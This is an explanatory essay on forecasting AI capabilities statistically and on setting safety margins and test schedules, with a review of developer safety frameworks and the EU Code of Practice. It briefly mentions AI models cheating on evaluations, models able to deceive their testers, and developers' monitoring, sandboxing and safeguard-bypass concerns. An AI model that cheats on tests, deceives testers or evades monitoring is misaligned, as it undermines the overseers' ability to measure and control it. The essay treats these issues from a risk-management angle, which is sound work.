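Conformal prediction, a technique from machine learning, sets limits directly from past errors. Suppose a forecaster knows four past errors, and the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all five. The next error then has a one-in-five chance of being the largest, so a limit set by adding the largest past error to the forecast will hold 80% of the time, whatever the distribution of the errors. A 95% limit requires at least 19 past errors.

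This works only if the errors are equally likely to occur in any order, a condition called exchangeability. When progress speeds up, the latest errors tend to be the largest, so the limit fails too often.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed this condition by adjusting the intervals after every result:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − err_t)

Here α is the forecaster's long-run target miss rate, and α_t is a working rate that determines the next interval. A lower working rate gives a wider interval. The error term err_t is 1 if the last result fell outside its interval and 0 if it fell inside, and the step size γ sets how much each result changes the working rate. With a target of 20% and a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers the working rate by four percentage points and each hit raises it by one. The working rate stays level only if there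 is one miss for every four hits, which matches the 20% target.

The working rate can't drift away indefinitely. If it falls below zero, the interval becomes unlimited, so the next result is a hit and the rate rises again. If it goes above 100%, the interval is empty, so the next result is a miss. The working rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since it moves by γ × (α − err_t) each time, this also limits how far the average miss rate over T forecasts can be from the target:

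|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (T × γ)

The starting value α₁ is usually the target. The guarantee holds however the process changes, but it applies only to the average. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore describes it as weaker than the usual conformal guarantee.

With a target of 20% and a step size of 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.85 / (0.05 × T), or 17/T. After ten forecasts it is 1.7, so the average miss rate is guaranteed to be within 170 percentage points of the target. No miss rate can be more than 80 points from 20%, so this bound rules out nothing. The bound first rules out some average miss rates after 22 forecasts. Guaranteeing an average within five points of the target takes 340 forecasts, or more than 28 years at one forecast a month.

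Too many misses are usually worse for safety than too few, and the same reasoning gives a tighter bound on excess misses. Because the working rate can't fall below −γ, the average miss rate can exceed the target by at most (α₁ + γ) / (T × γ), or 5/T in this example. This bound would still allow seven misses in ten forecasts, and it would take 100 forecasts to reduce the possible excess to five percentage points.

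A larger step size shortens the wait but makes the intervals erratic. With a step size of 0.5, 52 forecasts would be enough for the two-sided guarantee of five points. But a single miss would take the working rate from 20% to −20%, making the next interval unlimited. An unlimited interval always contains the result, so it counts as a success, but a developer can't use it to rule anything out. Someone who knew nothing about AI could reach a miss rate of 20% by giving an unlimited interval four times out of five and an empty one the fifth time.

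The method does much better with financial data. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a target miss rate of 10% and a step size of 0.005. They fitted their forecasts to the previous 1,250 trading days. A version with a fixed working rate failed badly at times, for instance on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's miss rate stayed close to the target throughout. They highlight four stocks where the fixed version had clearly failed, but report that the adaptive version performed well on all 12.

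A forecaster might predict every task separately to get hundreds of results from AI evaluations, since METR's January suite has 228 tasks. Related tasks would not invalidate the guarantee, because it does not require independent results. But it assumes that the forecaster sees each result before setting the next interval, and a new model's results all arrive at about the same time. If they were surprising, the forecaster could correct the intervals only for the next model.

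The update rule may still be sensible to follow. A forecaster who wants 80% limits should widen them after a miss by about four times as much as they narrow them after a hit. But with so few results, they should present the limits as judgement, not as a statistical guarantee.

### Correcting a forecast by its latest error

Economists have long had to forecast after structural breaks, such as a lasting change in the growth rate of a series. One simple remedy, called an intercept correction, is to assume that the latest error will happen again:

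Corrected forecast = original forecast + latest error

If the best model's time horizon is one doubling above the trend line, the forecaster moves the line up by one doubling and keeps its slope. For a straight trend, this is the same as projecting from the latest model at the old growth rate. *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change* finds that suitable corrections can improve the forecasts of some standard economic models after a structural break.

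The correction also carries over any noise in the latest result. Suppose that results scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of s, and that the trend has jumped by J. The mean squared error of the next forecast is

Without correction: J² + s²

With correction: 2 × s²

The correction helps if the jump is larger than the usual scatter. With a scatter of half a doubling and a jump of one doubling, it reduces the typical error from 1.1 doublings to 0.7. If there was no jump, it increases the typical error from 0.5 to 0.7. A forecaster can limit that increase by using the average of several recent errors, but the forecasts will then adjust more slowly to a real jump.

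After a change in the growth rate, the correction removes the existing error, but a new one builds up. In the earlier example, where the doubling time falls from 207 days to 89, results are one doubling above the old trend after 156 days. A forecaster who raised the forecast by one doubling then, but kept the old growth rate, would be one doubling too low again by day 312.

The correction also depends on a reliable latest result. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol changes by more than four doublings depending only on how METR treats cheating, a larger difference than most structural breaks would cause.

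### How much old data to keep

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that a forecaster who believes growth has changed can be wrong to discard all the data from before the change. Old data biases the estimate toward the old growth rate, but an estimate based on only a few new observations may be so noisy that some bias is worth accepting.

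When the doubling time falls from 207 days to 89, the growth rate rises from about 1.8 to 4.1 doublings a year. A forecaster who keeps using the old rate is off by 2.3 doublings a year. Suppose a new frontier model comes out every month and scatters around the new trend by half a doubling. The table shows the typical error in the estimated growth rate, in doublings a year, if the forecaster knows the date of the break and the exact old rate.

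| Models since the break | Old rate only | New models only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With data from four new models, the outdated rate is more accurate than an estimate from the new data alone, and combining the two is more accurate than either. After a year, including the old data improves the estimate very little.

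To find the best mixture, the forecaster would have to know the size of the break, which is part of what they are trying to estimate. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* shows that the best amount of data depends heavily on the size and direction of the break and on which features of the process changed. It also warns that the sample after a break is usually small, even when the full record is long, so formulas derived for large samples may be inaccurate.

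Growth seems to have sped up in 2024, and forecasters now have more than two years of results from the faster period, so they can rely mainly on those. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that growth sped up again in late 2025. If so, forecasters have much less data on the newest rate and would be wise to keep giving some weight to the earlier one.

Forecasters who can't tell when the growth rate changed can average the rates from several periods. METR's January doubling times of 196.5, 131 and 89 days correspond to growth rates that average 2.9 doublings a year, or one doubling every 125 days. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, this gives a time horizon of about 45 hours at the end of 2026, close to the 40 hours or so implied by the press report on METR's November results. One close match could easily be luck, but averaging at least keeps the forecast from depending entirely on one choice of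 period.

### How software engineers forecast failures

Each time a program fails in testing, software engineers try to remove the fault and run it again, so they keep changing the process they are measuring. A reliability growth model uses the lengths of the successive failure-free periods to estimate how reliable the program is now and predict how its reliability will change.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a command and control system whose estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130. Total testing time grew almost twelvefold over the same period, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later testing finds rarer ones and each repair helps less. In data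 from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

No growth model is accurate for every program, and engineers can't tell in advance which one will suit theirs. They can run several on the same program's history and compare each model's earlier predictions with the failures that followed. Littlewood and colleagues also developed a way to recalibrate a model with its own past errors. If F(t) is the model's stated probability of a failure by time t, and G(u) is the share of past cases in which the outcome fell at or below the model's stated percentile u, the corrected probability is

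F*(t) = G(F(t))

An AI forecaster can make the same correction. If only 60% of past results fell below the forecaster's stated 80th percentile, that percentile was in practice a 60th percentile. To get an 80% limit, the forecaster has to use the higher stated percentile that 80% of past results fell below. With only five results, though, the observed share can change only in steps of 20 percentage points, so the correction would be very crude.

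Recalibration also assumes that the forecaster will keep making the same kind of mistake. The SWE-bench Verified forecasts for 2025 were too high, and a correction learned from them would have made the forecasts for Cybench worse.

Littlewood and Strigini add that the tests must be statistically representative of how people will use the program, and that a repair can introduce a new fault. A developer repairing the safeguards of one deployed model might approximately meet these conditions if it counts each successful bypass as a failure. But attackers change their methods after each repair, so past attempts may not represent later ones. A new AI model fits these conditions even less, because the developer has replaced most of the system instead of fixing one fault.

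### The limits of failure-free evidence

The best result a test can give is no failures at all. Littlewood and Strigini ask what an engineer can conclude from it. They assume that the program fails at a constant but unknown rate and that, before the test, the engineer considers every possible rate equally plausible. After a failure-free period of length t₀, the probability of no failure for a further period t is

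P = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000 without failing, and a 9% chance of running for another 10,000. A common requirement for civil aircraft allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, an engineer with no other evidence would first have to observe a billion such hours, which would take about 114,000 years with a single copy.

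The exact odds depend on the assumption that all rates are equally plausible, which Littlewood and Strigini call rather unrealistic. Engineers usually have some reason to expect a program to work, but a short test adds little to that expectation. In one example, an engineer tests a program for a thousand hours and wants to be 50% confident that it will then run for a million hours without failing. To end up with that confidence, the engineer must have been 46% confident before the test. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that better statistics won't solve the problem, because there is too little evidence.

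The result applies most directly to one AI model that stays the same. By itself, three months of the incident-free use that METR cited for Claude Opus 4.6 would give a 50% chance of three more months without an incident and a 20% chance of twelve more. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because METR had other evidence. They could be too optimistic, though, since they assume that people keep using the model in the same way and that someone would notice and report an incident.

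### A run of models that failed the test

Suppose that ten successive frontier models have all failed a test of dangerous capability. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a similar case, in which a company has used a development method n times and every product has met its reliability target. If each use is an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success, and all values of that chance were equally plausible at the start, the probability that the next product also succeeds is

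(n + 1) / (n + 2)

For the dangerous-capability test, a "success" is a model that fails the test. If ten models in a row failed, the probability that the next one also fails would be 11/12, or 92%. The probability that the next ten all fail would be 11/21, or 52%, which is again about even.

Even this modest reassurance is too strong for frontier models. The formula holds only if every model has the same chance of passing, but developers try to make each model more capable than the last. Suppose the best model's time horizon starts at 30 minutes and doubles with every second release, and a model passes the test once its horizon reaches 16 hours. The first ten models fail, the tenth with a horizon of about 11 hours. The eleventh is certain to pass, but the formula gives it only an 8% chance.

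A forecaster who looked at the time horizons would have expected this, because the scores contain information that a list of failures leaves out. Ten failures that came steadily closer to a pass are more worrying than ten in which no model made progress on any step of the task. The failures may also share a cause. If the testers used the same weak scaffold for all ten models, better elicitation might have changed several results at once, so the failures would count as fewer than ten independent ones.

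Littlewood and Strigini warn that arguments from old products to a new one require the products to be very similar, and that software engineers have no convincing way to measure that similarity. A run of past test failures is useful evidence about a slightly updated version of an existing model. If the new model was trained with a new method or much more compute, the developer should give that run very little weight and rely on scores and trends instead.

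### Which methods AI forecasters can use

| Method | Data needed | Data available for AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting broken limits | About 35 independent results to detect a 20% limit that fails 40% of the time | Seven separate outcomes, mostly from one year | Too early to pass or fail a forecaster, but worth recording now |
| Testing for clusters | A long series of forecasts for periods that don't overlap | Almost none at a lead time of one year | No formal test yet; treat several misses in a row as a warning |
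| Green, amber and red zones | Limits and responses that everyone agrees on in advance | Forecasters can calculate zones for any number of results | Usable now, mainly for its amber zone |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Hundreds of forecasts, each with a result before the next | A few dozen frontier models | The guarantee is no use yet; the update rule is a reasonable habit |
| Correction by the latest error | One reliable recent result and an estimate of the usual scatter | Available, except when the score itself is in dispute | Usable now after a jump; too weak when growth has sped up |
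| Weighting data from before and after a break | At least several results since the break | More than two years since the 2024 speedup, much less for any later one | Usable now; average several periods if the date is unclear |
| Reliability growth models | Many failures and repairs of one system in realistic use | Developers may have this for a deployed model's safeguards | Possible for one model's safeguards, not for successive models |
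| Recalibration | Dozens of past forecasts with similar errors | A handful, with errors in both directions | Not yet |
| Failure-free periods | A period about as long as the one to forecast, under the same conditions | Months of use for each model | Weak evidence for an unchanged model, and close to none for a much stronger one |

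## Setting safety margins and test dates from uncertain forecasts

A developer that has a forecast still has to decide how far below the capability threshold a model must score and how soon to test again. A developer that tests less often needs a wider margin.

Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours and the best model has reached 10, which leaves a fourfold margin. Models use that up in two doublings, which take 414 days if time horizons double every 207 days and 178 days if they double every 89 days. But those are the dates when the estimate reaches the threshold, and the upper limit gets there sooner:

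Days left = doubling time × log₂(M / (r × e))

M is the margin, r is the upper limit divided by the estimate, and e is the factor by which better prompts, tools or scaffolds might later lengthen the time horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5, r was 2.3. With no allowance for better elicitation (e = 1), a fourfold margin (M = 4) lasts 165 days at the slower growth rate and 71 at the faster one. If better elicitation might lengthen the time horizon by half (e = 1.5), the same margin lasts only 44 and 19 days. For Opus 4.6, r was 5.5, so a fourfold margin would already have been used up on the day of the test.

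The developer can also solve for the margin. It needs enough room to last until the next test, plus the time to run that test and put safeguards in place:

M = r × e × 2^((days between tests + lead time) / doubling time)

The table assumes an r of 2.3, an e of 1.5 and a lead time of 60 days. The last column gives the longest estimated time horizon acceptable with a 40-hour threshold, first for the slower growth rate and then for the faster one.

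| Time between tests | Margin if horizons double every 207 days | Margin if they double every 89 days | Longest acceptable horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.7 times | 7.0 times | 8.6 h or 5.8 h |
| 3 months | 5.7 times | 11 times | 7.0 h or 3.6 h |
| 6 months | 7.8 times | 23 times | 5.1 h or 1.7 h |

Testing every three months instead of every six halves the required margin when growth is fast, but makes much less difference when growth is slow. No schedule can bring the margin below 3.45, the product of r and e. To go lower, the developer needs more precise tests or better elicitation.

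Multiplying several cautious allowances can make the margin wider than necessary. If three independent uncertainties could each add one doubling at their 95% limits, multiplying them gives an eightfold margin. A combined 95% allowance would be only about 3.3-fold, assuming normal errors on the doubling scale, because all three are unlikely to reach their limits at once. The uncertainties may be linked, though, since a new kind of scaffold could both improve old models and speed up the trend.

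### Why the average date is too late

Suppose a forecaster considers METR's three doubling times, 89, 131 and 196.5 days, equally likely. A fourfold margin, which is two doublings, would last 178, 262 or 393 days. The average is 278 days, but a developer that scheduled its next test for day 278 would be late in two of the three cases.

How early to act depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. If p is the probability that safeguards are needed by a certain date, F is the cost of adding them needlessly and L is the cost of lacking them when they are needed, the developer should have them ready when

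p > F / (F + L)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once p passes 10%. In the example, the fastest case alone has a probability of one in three, so the developer should plan for 178 days.

Estimating L is the hard part. Forecasters' estimates of the risk of a large human-caused epidemic differed 200-fold even within the middle half of the group. If estimates of L differed as much, one person might want safeguards at a probability of 10% and another at 0.06%. Better capability forecasts would not resolve that disagreement.

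### Fixed margins in the early policies

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute had risen fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts both the calculation used in training and gains from more efficient algorithms. The policy also required a sixfold buffer, so a model just outside it would need six times its effective compute to reach the threshold. If the next test came after a fourfold rise, the model would still need a further 1.5-fold increase to reach it.

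Anthropic's example of a normal year of progress is a threefold rise in compute and a threefold gain in efficiency, which together raise effective compute ninefold. At that pace, effective compute takes about seven and a half months to rise fourfold, so the three-month limit would usually have come first.

In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold rule but extended the time limit to six months of accumulated post-training improvements. It had found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, along with a rule to spend 1% of compute on elicitation, because evaluation science was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer should be. Instead, evaluators had to match the effort they expected from attackers and estimate informally how further research would change the results.

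*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticised the wording of the new schedule, which said Anthropic would "routinely" check whether six months had passed or effective compute had risen fourfold. The critic wanted a plain promise of a full assessment at least every six months. A reply written on Anthropic's behalf argued that the policy already promised this. The difference matters only if the checks are infrequent. If Anthropic checked every two months, almost eight months could pass between full assessments.

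Anthropic could not defend the size of its sixfold buffer, which was a good reason to drop it. But outsiders can check whether a company kept to such a buffer more easily than they can check an informal estimate.

### Better use of the same model

A margin also has to cover improvements made to a model after training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed such improvements, including tools, prompting methods, scaffolds and ways of choosing the best of several answers. They converted each gain into the increase in training compute that would have produced the same benchmark result. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning a model for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

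A single fivefold gain would use up most of Anthropic's old sixfold buffer, and a twentyfold gain would far exceed it. At ninefold growth a year, a fivefold gain equals about nine months of progress and a twentyfold gain about 16. Developers can't just multiply the gains from several techniques, because two techniques may fix the same weakness. Davidson and colleagues also relied on published results instead of running their own experiments. A technique that helps on one benchmark may do nothing on another.

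Different scaffolds also brought large gains in later tests of Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's kernel task and GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Those results are in other units and don't convert directly into a factor for time horizons, so the e of 1.5 in the table is only an illustration. Developers could estimate e by rerunning an old model with new scaffolds every few months.

### What the developers require now

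Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, has no fixed multiple for the margin. The company must publish a Risk Report, an overall assessment of the danger from its models, every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis in two cases:

- when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed
- within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed

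A Risk Report may be up to 30 days out of date when published, so its evidence can be about seven months old when the next one appears. Over seven months, time horizons would double at the slower rate and grow more than fivefold at the faster one. The separate analyses cover much of this gap for new models, but they depend on Anthropic's judgement of what counts as significant.

One of the policy's thresholds can also depend on a forecast. Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated research as crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, AI is plausibly a substantial cause of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. It does not have to publish a date by which it expects this. Its plans for building safeguards are in a separate roadmap, and GovAI notes that the roadmap's goals are not hard commitments. Anthropic could therefore forecast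 correctly and still not have the safeguards ready in time.

OpenAI's 2025 framework ties tests to models instead of a calendar. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework gave no details of the capability tests and did not yet specify the response to Critical capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI added rules for earlier stages, and it now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for three stages: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse and misalignment after release.

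Google DeepMind builds a safety margin into its capability levels. According to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), it runs early-warning evaluations and applies safeguards before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, its name for a capability threshold. Once a model reaches such a level, the company reviews a detailed safety argument before releasing the model. For advanced AI research capabilities, it also reviews one before large-scale internal use. In April 2026, it added lower Tracked Capability Levels in some areas to detect less extreme risks sooner.

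The right time to test also depends on the kind of danger. The Frontier Model Forum explains that misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide access to a model, so developers can test for it close to release. A model that can act on its own, deceive its testers or help a sophisticated thief could be dangerous during training. For those capabilities, a margin that lasts until the release date is too short.

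### The European duty to forecast

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks companies that sign it to define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For every risk with such tiers, a company's safety framework must contain "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached.

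The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Companies may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates made with other providers. They must justify the estimate, state their assumptions and uncertainties, and make their best efforts to collect information for it by monitoring models after release.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's drafters assumed that the Act's rules on systemic risk would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

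Companies must forecast when they expect to have a model above the next tier, which is usually later than when their tests stop ruling that tier out. A company could therefore give an honest forecast of 18 months and have its tests stop ruling the tier out after six. Another rule comes closer to covering the earlier date by requiring companies to list the foreseeable conditions under which their argument for a model's safety would no longer hold, such as, presumably, a score above a certain cut-off. But they don't have to estimate when those conditions will arise.

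The code also requires a safety margin but doesn't specify its size. Samwald and colleagues want the margin to account for later capability improvements, weak elicitation, failing safeguards and the past accuracy of similar assessments. If a company can foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable, it must take measures before proceeding. Companies must also run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by time, training compute or stage of development. They must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

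Regulators could eventually score the forecasts, because companies must give the EU's AI Office their full frameworks and keep a log of changes. The public may not be able to, because companies have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### Treating the threshold as crossed

When tests can no longer rule out that a model has reached a threshold, the developer can apply the safeguards as if it had. In April 2025, OpenAI judged o3 and o4-mini to be below the High level in all three areas it tracks. Three months later, it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. In February 2026, it did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

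This rule is quick to apply and doesn't require the developer to settle what the model can do, but false alarms delay work and use a lot of computing power. After the Hugging Face attack and the first signs that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. Many other jobs stopped until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI was responding to both events, so these effects can't be attributed to the precautionary finding alone. Because of that finding, OpenAI extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

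OpenAI later concluded that Astra was Critical, so by its own account this was not a false alarm. If it had concluded otherwise, it could have lifted the restrictions after losing several weeks of work on some projects. But if OpenAI fails to recognize that a model is Critical, it can't undo the mistake once someone has stolen the model or used it in an attack.

A wrong rating can also harm users. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI claims that its researchers used the model to find 81 serious new flaws in the Firefox browser and to help write working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel. If the rating were too high, the restricted release would needlessly delay defenders in finding and fixing such flaws.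 If OpenAI had rated the model too low and released it widely, attackers could have found them too.

A long series of precautionary ratings also makes each one less informative, because outsiders can't tell a model that has reached the level from one the developer couldn't test. And if no harm follows, nobody learns whether the safeguards prevented it or were unnecessary.

### Surveys, trials and outside assessors

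A survey takes days, so a developer can finish it before a release. But a developer that wants to act at a probability of 10% can't use a form like the one Anthropic gave its staff for Opus 4.6, which grouped all probabilities below 50% together. Asking for a specific probability would fix this and let others score how accurate the respondents were. It would not remove the bias of employees who know their answers could delay a release, and outside experts may know too little about the model. Surveys probably work best alongside other evidence. OpenAI used both test results and expert assessments when it concluded it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra.

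Uplift trials measure what people can do with a model more directly, but they are slow, and stronger models may be available by the time the results arrive. Like the novice laboratory trial, they can also be too small to detect real effects, so the Frontier Model Forum advises caution about negative results. It also points out that trials can exaggerate the danger, because organisers provide a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain. Developers can still use an old trial as a reference point and plan to run a new one once scores on cheaper tests have risen by a set amount.

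Outside assessors can find mistakes that a company has missed or has reason to overlook, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's survey. Anthropic's policy requires an external review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The EU code goes further by giving independent evaluators free access to a company's most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe.

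Assessors can't restore an upper limit on a model's capability if nobody has hard enough tasks. They can judge whether the other evidence is convincing, and they may conclude, as the developer did, that they cannot rule out dangerous performance. They can still raise false alarms or miss real dangers, though an assessor with no stake in the release has less reason to accept a weak argument.

A developer can use these methods in sequence. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some companies add safeguards strong enough for the whole range of plausible capabilities, give a limited group access to the model, and continue testing. The developer should decide at the start which result would lift the precautionary rating, because otherwise a mistaken rating may stay in place indefinitely. It should also set a date for reviewing the safeguards, because safeguards strong enough for today's plausible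 range may be too weak after two more doublings.
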